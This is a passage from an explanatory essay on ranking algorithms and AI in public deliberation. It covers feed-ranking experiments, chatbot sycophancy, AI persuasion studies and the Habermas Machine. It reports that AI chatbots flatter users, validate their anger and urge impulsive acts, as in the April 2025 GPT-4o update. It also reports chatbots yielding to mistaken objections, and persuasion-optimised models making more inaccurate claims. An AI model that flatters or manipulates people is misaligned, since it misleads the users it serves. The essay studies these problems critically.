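The Challenge also didn't measure revenue, which is not the same as time spent. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* reports an earlier experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random set of users for six weeks. They spent less time on the sites, saw fewer ads and moved some of their time to other platforms. A companion survey experiment suggested that toxic posts hold attention by making people curious. The paper concludes that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and keeping engagement. Mateusz Stalinski worked on both this study and the Challenge. The results on X may have differed partly because the Uprank rankings kept every post and changed only the order, while hiding posts left users with less to read.

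Companies also care whether people keep coming back. In their workshop summary, Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that engagement ranking retains users, and that platforms can retain still more by adding measures of quality and users' answers to surveys. A feed on which people spend a few minutes less each day could still be good for business if fewer of them quit. The Challenge's published results don't include retention on each platform, although the researchers preregistered a plan to measure it.

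Other work suggests that a ranking can be both relevant and less extreme. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to reorder the videos that YouTube suggested alongside real viewing histories. Instructions to match only the person's interests made the suggestions more relevant but politically narrower. With added instructions to vary the viewpoints and demote conspiratorial or extreme videos, the lists had much less of that material near the top and were still more relevant than YouTube's own. The study used recorded histories, so it didn't test whether people would watch the reordered suggestions.

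### Would a platform-wide change do more?

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone, partly because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. A participant might have spent ten minutes with the altered feed on a computer and an hour with the ordinary one on a phone.

More exposure should increase the effect, provided the ranking works on the content phones show. Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026) quotes figures from a Meta court filing showing that people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, on content from friends or accounts they follow. The rest went mostly to recommended videos. The Challenge's classifiers analyzed text, and the extension left videos that had no captions where they were in the feed. A platform could analyze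 the videos too, but nobody has shown that promoting "constructive" videos changes how people feel about the other party.

They also expect effects to spread between users, since less polarized people share less polarizing material. The earlier toxicity experiment gives this some support. Stalinski reports that people who saw less toxic content also wrote less of it, so their followers would have seen less. The Challenge, like the other feed experiments, changed too few feeds to detect this spread, or to detect many users leaving a platform because its feed changed. Some users in the toxicity experiment spent more time elsewhere, and if the angriest people left a reformed platform for another one, the platform's averages would improve without any change in the country as a whole.

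The effect on creators could be larger than either. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of Congress, who got far more engagement for attacking the other party than for describing their achievements in office. Politicians can see those numbers. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what there is to read. If a senator's explanation of a housing bill reached more voters than an insult, the senator would have a reason to write more explanations.

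Creators respond to what the classifier detects, which may not be what its designers wanted. The researchers had planned to reward nuance as well, but dropped that classifier because it mostly picked long comments. If a platform had adopted it, politicians would have learned to write longer posts. The remaining classifiers could be exploited in similar ways. For example, a post attacking tenants might score well if it opened with a touching story about the senator's grandmother and expressed respect for renters. Almost nobody who wrote the posts in the experiment knew about the ranking, so no one had a reason to try this, and the classifiers worked under the best conditions they are likely to get.

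The argument about phones is the safest of these. The factors in the others could make the effect several times larger or cancel it, and the experiment cannot show which.

### A small effect that continues, or a large one that fades

A review by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, which Stray and colleagues cite, found that attempts to reduce partisan hostility lower it by an average of 5.4 degrees. Most of these attempts are one-off exercises, such as watching a video, taking a quiz or having a conversation. Their effects are more than three times as large as the Challenge's, but they wear off.

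Which is better depends on how quickly the effects wear off. If an effect of 5.4 degrees halved every two weeks, it would drop below 1.5 in less than four weeks. After that, a feed that sustained a 1.5-degree effect would do more, and the platform wouldn't have to persuade anyone to watch another video. For a single important evening, such as a town meeting about the rent cap, the one-off exercise would be better.

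The Prosocial Ranking Challenge goes further and calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding," but the experiment doesn't support that. It found an average effect while the rankings were running, and didn't survey participants after the extension stopped changing their feeds. A platform has the advantage that it can keep a ranking on indefinitely, but if it turned the ranking off, people might drift back within weeks, as participants in the Dallas weekend drifted back toward their old policy positions.

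### When bridging pushes out the argument

Facebook tried a form of bridging years before the Challenge. Stray and colleagues cite a leaked document in which Meta used approval from diverse users as a signal for ranking comments, an idea that its 2020 internal study had supported. Comments suit this approach better than a whole feed does, because comments under one post are mostly about the same thing, while a feed ranks posts on unrelated topics, such as rents and bread recipes, against each other.

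In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues tested a simple bridging formula on 70 million web links that people had shared on Facebook. The formula improved the quality of the sites among the top-ranked links, but it could also push down links about controversial topics.

To see why, suppose a feed has room for two of the four invented posts below, and the formula scores each post by the lower of its two approval ratings.

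| Post | Landlords who approve | Tenants who approve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 80% | 75% | 75 |
| Photo of a restored bridge | 70% | 72% | 70 |
| How a rent cap worked in another city | 45% | 40% | 40 |
| Jab at landlords | 5% | 70% | 5 |

The recipe and the photo rank highest, so readers see neither the explainer nor the jab, even though the formula correctly ranked the explainer far above the jab. The feed looks harmonious because the disagreement is gone. Milli and colleagues suggest that platforms take topics into account when ranking if they want to keep them all represented. The platform could set aside one place for housing and rank the housing posts only against each other. The explainer would then appear with its score of 40.

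This fixes the arithmetic, but a platform still has to define the topics and choose how much space each one gets. The Challenge's Diverse Approval ranking did a rough version of this. It replaced political and social posts only with other political and social posts, and made sure they filled at least 15% of the feed. Within that category, it could still replace a post on a divisive subject with one on an easy subject. From November 14, it also screened out city and state politics so that everything it added would interest a national audience. That rule would have excluded a post about a local dispute over a rent cap, where landlords and tenants might meet and vote.

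### From the experiment to a public feed

Several members of the team are now building a feed that anyone can use. Their research project, GreenEarth, is based at the University of California, Berkeley and Georgetown University, and its feed runs on Bluesky. *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026) explains that people kept mistaking the feed for one about climate change, so the project renamed it MySky in August 2026. It had more than 60,000 daily users by then.

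AT Protocol's *MySky*, by Stray, describes how the MySky feed ranks posts using two scores. One predicts whether the user will like, share or comment on a post. The other estimates how constructive the post is, using the Jigsaw classifiers. The two count equally unless the user moves a slider, and a panel shows how each score affected a post's position. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) adds that the constructiveness score also penalizes scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity, which makes it most like Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic. MySky currently scores only a post's content, but its designers hope eventually to consider who responds well to the post and where those people sit in the network, as Community Notes does.

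The Challenge's results don't transfer directly to MySky. Stray writes that the experiment "showed that bridging feeds measurably reduce affective polarization," but none of its five rankings gave half the weight to predicted engagement. MySky's users also chose their feed, and people who pick a constructive feed may be the ones who need it least. Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use such controls on large platforms, so an optional slider on Facebook or X might reach only a small, unusually motivated minority.

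MySky could still help answer some questions the Challenge left open. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that open networks such as Bluesky let independent researchers change the recommender itself, whereas a browser extension can only alter what a platform has already sent. A Bluesky feed also reaches phones, so a randomized trial could test whether more exposure increases the effect and whether the effect lasts after people switch back. In the project's October 2026 statement of aims, *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) invites other platforms to copy the ranking but gives no results yet on how it affects users' attitudes.

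## Chatbots trained for approval or for persuasion

A feed such as MySky can only rearrange what people have written. A chatbot writes its own replies, so its developer can reward almost any quality in them, including their effect on the reader. Developers already reward answers that users like, and researchers have trained some chatbots to change users' minds. Both objectives affect how people judge political questions and their own conflicts, though neither has much to do with deliberation.

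### How a mild preference for agreement becomes flattery

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that tenants who support the rent cap want something for nothing, and asks whether she is right. In answer A, the chatbot agrees and lists three facts in her favor. In answer B, it grants that a cap may lead some owners to sell, then explains that many tenants fear sudden increases more than high rents. When raters compare the two answers, 60% prefer A.

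The reward model usually treats the probability of a rater preferring A as depending on the two answers' scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A 60% preference therefore puts A's score about 0.41 above B's. If further training finds the best balance between high scores and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the odds of the chatbot giving A instead of B become

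$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \; e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

Here *π*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of an answer before this training, *π* is its probability afterward, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot initially gives A and B equally often. When *β* is 1, it gives A 60% of the time after training, which matches the raters. When *β* is 0.1, the odds of A are 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1, so Ruth and other users get the flattering answer 98% of the time, even though raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

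Real training mixes many signals and may stop well short of this balance, but flattery can appear even if nobody in the process wants it. The problem is probably worse when the ratings come from users' thumbs-up clicks because, unlike a hired rater judging an answer to someone else's question, Ruth would be judging an answer about whether she is right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, went wrong. The company began releasing the update on April 24, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, staff responded by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time,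 according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI trains its models on several such signals and gives each a weight, much as a feed combines its predictions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check."

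Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores answer B 0.3 higher than A, and the thumbs signal scores A 0.4 higher than B. B wins by 0.1 if the thumbs signal has half the weight of the main one, but A wins by 0.1 if the weights are equal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives neither the real weights nor a separate test of each change, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed to the problem.

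OpenAI's checks before release also favored the update. Its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the test and trial results. The trial had measured thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering model would tend to do well on all three.

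In May 2025, OpenAI said its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavior problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should reduce flattery that people tire of. But Ruth could be satisfied for years with a chatbot that never told her what tenants are afraid of, and none of the listed reward signals would detect what she had missed.

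### Flattery in personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. One set of prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

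This comparison makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Humans sided with these posters 0% of the time only because the researchers chose the posts that way, and a fair-minded stranger would also have excused a few of the posters. Cheng and colleagues checked the result against other human judges and still found the models more lenient. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent documents. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

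Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the flattering replies on scales from 1 to 7.

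| | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Making the tone friendlier or more machine-like did not change these judgments. Telling people that the reply came from a human did not change them either, although people trusted the reply more when they believed that.

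Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they trusted the flattering model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. A company that trains on ratings or return visits would therefore favor flattering replies, which left people less willing to apologize.

However, the comparison chatbot wasn't neutral. According to the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." They left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. The gap between the two groups could therefore come from flattery, condemnation, or both. The experiments show that people prefer a chatbot that excuses them to one that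 condemns them, but not that they would reject one that took both parties seriously.

In an exploratory analysis more relevant to deliberation, the flattering replies were much less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. If this also happens with political questions, a chatbot that agrees with Ruth will harm her understanding mostly by leaving the tenants out.

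### Flattery in political conversations

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o about gun control. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the person's view, told it to question that view, or gave it no instructions. A control group talked with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health care.

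Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the flattering chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than the control group's and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This limits the worry about political echo chambers, since most people use chatbots without asking for flattery. In the personal conflicts, by contrast, ordinary models endorsed users about as often as the deliberately flattering one. Developers may have trained their models to be more careful about gun control than about quarrels with a roommate.

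The third experiment separated the effect of a flattering chatbot's facts from the effect of its praise. Some chatbots supported or challenged the user with facts, and others did so without any. Flattering chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeing ones did, but only when the chatbots provided facts. Praise mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Removing the compliments would therefore make a chatbot less pleasant but do little to change its effect on opinions, which came from its choice of facts.

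Users saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although both gave only one side of the argument. A developer who tried to make a chatbot fair by training it on users' ratings of fairness could end up making it flattering instead.

Chatbots also have difficulty keeping to an accurate answer when the user objects. Iyer describes a test on mathematical and medical questions in which models gave way to the user in 58% of interactions. That figure includes cases where the user was right and the model should have changed its answer. But objections with citations were the most likely to lead models to wrong answers. Someone like Ruth, who can cite several studies of rent control, might get less resistance than someone with only a hunch.

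### Training a chatbot to persuade

Developers could avoid flattery by rewarding a chatbot for changing the user's mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasive chatbots can be. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement on the issue, both before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

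In the largest test of training for persuasion, researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model that predicted how far a reply would move the user's rating, rather than how much a rater would like the reply. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the rating most. This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Overall, post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

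Models told to use facts and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.60 points on average, 27% more than the 8.34 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the user's demographics, politics and stated reasons, a common fear about AI persuasion, added only 0.43 points. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points.

One of the instructions that failed was to use deep canvassing, a technique in which the canvasser listens without judging and invites people to talk about their own experiences. Deep canvassing persuaded people significantly less than the basic request did. Sanders and Young wanted deliberation to make more room for this kind of talk. A chatbot rewarded only for changing people's opinions would learn to do less of it and recite more facts.

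Much of the effect disappeared within a month, but between 36% and 42% of the immediate change from conversations with GPT-4o remained, which is still a lot for a conversation of a few minutes.

### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Models that made more claims persuaded more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change. They then used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but that share usually fell as persuasion rose.

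| Change to the model | Persuasion, in points | Share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the persuasion reward model (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on copies of persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling a model to make up facts (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

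The GPT-4o comparison is the most troubling because the researchers didn't cause the difference it showed. Some change in OpenAI's ordinary training made the model more persuasive and much less accurate. Outsiders can't tell what that change was, or whether OpenAI noticed its effect on persuasion.

Instructions to use facts and evidence also lowered accuracy. Under these instructions, 62% of claims by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, conversations contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false or misleading claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one across all conditions.

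False claims don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive, though. Telling Llama to fabricate made it less accurate but no more convincing, and across the conditions, inaccurate claims had no additional effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. A developer might therefore be able to penalize false claims without making the chatbot much less persuasive. The chatbot would be more honest but would still argue for a single side.

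*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that volume is what matters. The researchers compared newer models with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI models did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results.

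The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). They limited both together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

Stanford's online platform for Deliberative Polls keeps each speaker's turn short. A private chat with a chatbot has no such limit, so a user who writes one sentence may get a page of arguments back. Developers could limit the length of replies now, which would bring the exchange closer to a discussion between equals.

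Chatbots can also influence more than people's views on policy. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences in elections. In their own final experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did in text conversations.

All of these studies paid people to take part, so they don't show whether many people would sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot in ordinary life. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing make up 89.5% of what users do in political conversations with chatbots, so few people come for a debate. But someone looking up the arguments about a rent cap may be less on guard against a slanted selection of facts than someone who knows the chatbot is trying to persuade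 them.

### Being persuaded and being informed

Suppose a chatbot gives Ruth twenty accurate facts in favor of the rent cap, and her support rises from 2 to 4 out of 10. Another chatbot gives a tenant twenty accurate facts against it, and his support falls from 8 to 6. Both chatbots would earn the same reward for persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, researchers assigned models to argue for both liberal and conservative positions, so a high score meant that a model could change people's views, regardless of which side had the better case.

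Ruth and the tenant may both have learned something. Facts can inform and persuade people at the same time, and deliberation is supposed to let good evidence change opinions. But her new rating would look the same if six of the twenty facts had been false, or if the chatbot had left out a strong objection that would have brought her back to 2. To tell these cases apart, someone has to test what she knows, including facts that don't help the chatbot's side.

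*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey and a separate test of this kind. The survey, conducted after the United Kingdom's 2024 election, found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their vote. In the test, 1,147 people researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and afterward, they rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four topics from 1 to 7.

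Researching a topic widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones by 0.26 points. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02 points, and chatbot users finished about 10% sooner. Chatbots evidently didn't leave people misinformed, at least with the models and topics in the trial.

The claim that the two methods work equally well is less certain. The researchers decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible, but the plausible range for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore provide about a third less benefit than search, or 50% more.

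As people learned more about the topics they researched, they also came to agree more with progressive statements on those topics. The shift was similar for chatbot users and search users, so chatbots were no more responsible for it than search engines. As with the climate poll, it is hard to say whether better information caused the shift or whether the available material leaned one way.

A second trial, with 1,711 people, seems to contradict the persuasion experiments. Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support what the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen view, and neither instruction changed the results compared with ordinary GPT-4o. This may be partly because the persuasive chatbot argued for some statements and against others at random, so opposite effects could have canceled out in the average. The trial is reassuring about knowledge across a whole population,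 but a group that used a chatbot with a consistent slant could fare differently.

Even a perfect score on this test would miss part of what happened to Ruth during her evening with the tenants. She could learn to separate true claims about rents from false ones and still think the cap's supporters want something for nothing. To test for the rest, a developer could ask her to write out the tenants' case and have tenants judge whether they recognize it as their own. Doing this often enough for training would be slow and expensive, but a chatbot couldn't raise this score just by pleasing Ruth or by moving her from 2 to 4.

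## The Habermas Machine: AI-drafted group statements

Having tenants judge Ruth's account of their case is slow because it needs the people she disagrees with. The Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind, also relies on judgments from people on opposing sides, but it predicts most of them instead of collecting them. It writes a statement on behalf of a small group and aims for one that the members will endorse. This is a form of bridging, as in Community Notes, except that the system writes the text itself, from opinions the members have just given it.

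### From private opinions to a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system in the United Kingdom on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Several of the same researchers explain how it works in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026):

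1. Each member of a group of up to five people privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how much that person would agree with each draft. The system converts these predictions into a ranking for each person.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading drafts.
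5. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The language model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the selection starts again.

The 2024 experiments stopped after one round of criticism, and each question took about 15 minutes. The second model is a reward model, like those used to train chatbots, but it makes a separate prediction for each member instead of a single prediction for raters in general. The researchers trained it on rankings from earlier participants, and trained the drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly.

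Suppose Ruth is in a group with Omar, a tenant, and Priya, who owns her home. The language model writes three drafts about the rent cap:

- Draft A: Rents should rise by no more than 3% a year.
- Draft B: Rents should rise by no more than 3% a year during a tenancy, but owners may set a new rent for the next tenant.
- Draft C: Rents should be fair to both tenants and owners.

The reward model predicts how much each person would agree with each draft, here on a scale from 1 to 7. The numbers are invented.

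| | Ruth | Omar | Priya | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Draft B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4.67 |
| Draft C | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5.33 |

Ruth's predicted ranking is therefore C, B, A. Omar's is A, B, C, and Priya's is B, C, A. The system compares the drafts two at a time. Ruth and Priya prefer B to A, and Omar and Priya prefer B to C, so B beats each of the others by two votes to one and wins.

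Sometimes no draft beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Habermas Machine handles this with the Schulze method, a voting rule that gives more weight to larger majorities. With three drafts, it in effect ignores the narrowest majority.

Ruth might then object that draft B does nothing for an owner with a large repair bill, and the next drafts could add an exception. The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and found that the simulated election mattered most for endorsement. Training on real rankings also mattered. A fairly small, older model trained on them predicted people's choices better than a large general-purpose model.

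### What the 2024 experiments found

Across the experiments, with 5,734 participants in total, people preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that the lead was modest, with just over 56% preferring the AI's statements. The AI wrote a statement in seconds, compared with several minutes for the human mediators. Tessler and colleagues think the system is promising for its speed, fairness and capacity for larger groups, more than for beating human mediators.

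Participants preferred the revised statements to the first ones, even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort participants had put in. So the criticisms seem to have improved the text, at least in the critics' own judgment.

Participants' own positions also moved closer together. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes a passage from the study saying that this did not happen when people exchanged views directly without a mediator. This suggests that simply putting opponents in touch would not have worked as well. But a brief unmediated exchange is a poor stand-in for a Deliberative Poll, and convergence alone doesn't show that anyone rethought their position.

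The researchers estimated how much each opinion had influenced the group statement using text embeddings, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In the first round, minority views had influence roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them. After the criticisms, they had more than that, so a dissenter in a group of five would have had more than a fifth of the influence on the final text. One plausible reason is that people who dislike a draft have more to say about it.

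Whether the extra influence is fair depends partly on how much each person has at stake. Spang and Coeckelbergh titled their response to the study *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. In the rent-cap example, Priya's vote counts as much as Omar's, although she pays no rent and he could lose his home. Equal votes also require equally good predictions. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which would make those people's votes less accurate. Sanders and Young had a similar worry about people who speak less fluently in meetings.

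The researchers repeated the test in a virtual citizens' assembly, with participants who resembled the UK population. The findings held, and on some topics the views of separate groups moved in the same direction. Slanted statements from the mediator would be a worrying cause of such a shift, but the researchers found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs. In surveys afterward, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one.

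### Trusting a machine that seems neutral

The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned the source of that confidence in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's short summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method and model tuning. Participants may take the winning statement for an objective summary of the group's views, even though different choices would have produced another statement. Pearce quotes them as writing that different voting procedures "can generate very different collective choices from the same inputs."

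In the rent-cap example, C would win with 5.33 if the system picked the draft with the highest average score, mostly because of Ruth's 7. C would also win under a rule based only on the least satisfied person's score, since its lowest score is 4 and B's is 3. DeepMind researchers had tried versions of both rules in a 2022 predecessor. Averaging assumes that Ruth's 7 means the same as Omar's 7, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. Using rankings avoids the first problem and limits the second, but it loses the information that Ruth dislikes B quite strongly.

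Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the philosophy of technology, worries in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people who see the AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically. He suggests testing whether people judge identical statements differently when they come from an AI rather than a human. The result could go either way, since people in the experiments on flattery in personal conflicts trusted a reply more when they believed a human had written it.

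The 2026 essay addresses parts of this objection, although its authors had presented it at a workshop a month before the letter appeared. They treat distrust of algorithms as a danger too, and propose explaining to participants how the system works and letting them see the model's predictions about them and correct mistakes. Tessler and colleagues consider it an advantage that the voting rule is a separate, visible part of the system that a community could change, for instance to give minorities more weight.

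These are good proposals, but correcting predictions would not answer Cohen and Kugelberg. Ruth could confirm every number in her column and still not know that another rule would have selected C. The organizers would have to tell her which drafts would have won under other reasonable rules. If the same draft won under all of them, she would have more reason to trust it.

### Agreement without conversation

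Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the whole design. Participants write two texts and rank two sets of statements alone. They never address one another, defend a position or answer an argument. Any change in their opinions must therefore come from reading statements that an algorithm selected because people would probably accept them, rather than from an exchange of reasons between equals.

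The objection also concerns the system's purpose. DeepMind named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas because he expected agreement to emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández replies that Habermas wanted people to be open to agreement while they argue, but did not make agreement the goal, and even called consensus "unattainable." A discussion can still succeed if both sides come to see that their positions are irreconcilable. The Habermas Machine always selects a statement, so its process cannot end that way.

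Part of this criticism fits the 2022 predecessor better than the 2024 system. Palomo Hernández calls the system's standard of fairness utilitarian, meaning that it maximizes the group's total satisfaction, but the 2024 version uses rankings and doesn't add up satisfaction. The paper also analyzes the published design without observing anyone using it. Its main point still holds, since nobody disputes that the participants never talk to each other.

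Tessler and colleagues defend this privacy on the grounds that people may be more candid when no one else in the group can judge them, and that confident speakers can't dominate. They accept that the format loses some of the trust, empathy and reciprocity of a face-to-face meeting, but say it is still unknown whether a group needs these to write a good proposal and stand by it later. They intend the statement as material for further discussion, not as a binding decision, and assume that live conversation can take place elsewhere, with a human or automated moderator.

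The researchers respond to the charge of forcing agreement by saying that "common ground" can include a clear account of a disagreement, in the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y." That would be an improvement. Ruth and Omar might both endorse a statement that sudden rises are harmful, that they disagree about whether a cap would lead owners to sell, and that evidence from other cities would help. The objective allows this, since people can endorse an accurate description of their dispute. But the statements in the 2024 study expressed shared values, and the researchers haven't reported testing statements that describe disagreement.

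As Sætra points out, they also did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand each other better. Participants said in surveys that they had learned about other viewpoints, which is some evidence that they did. But Ruth reads only the group's statement, not Omar's own account of what a forced move would do to his children. If the drafting model leaves that account out, she has no way to learn of it.

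Pearce, a former labor organizer, adds that people who work out a common position themselves learn to disagree respectfully and find compromises, skills they can use elsewhere. They miss that practice if they use software to reach the position instead.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a later system that removes people even further from the discussion. On a public website, an AI agent interviews a user, stores notes on the user's views, and joins discussions on the user's behalf. The agents write statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks a winner. Users can correct anything their agent has said, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one.

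The agents' opinions were also alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. Similarity averaged 0.745 among opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 among those based on a fresh interview about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But in one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from their notes opened with the same phrase. When agents like these endorse a statement, it may largely be because the same language model produced both the statement and the endorsement.

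### When everyone endorses a vague statement

Draft C, which calls for rents that are fair to both tenants and owners, commits nobody to anything. It lost to draft B only because the reward model predicted that Priya would prefer B. If the model had predicted the reverse, C would have beaten both other drafts by two votes to one. The voting rule doesn't penalize vagueness, and every detail in a draft gives somebody a reason to rank it lower.

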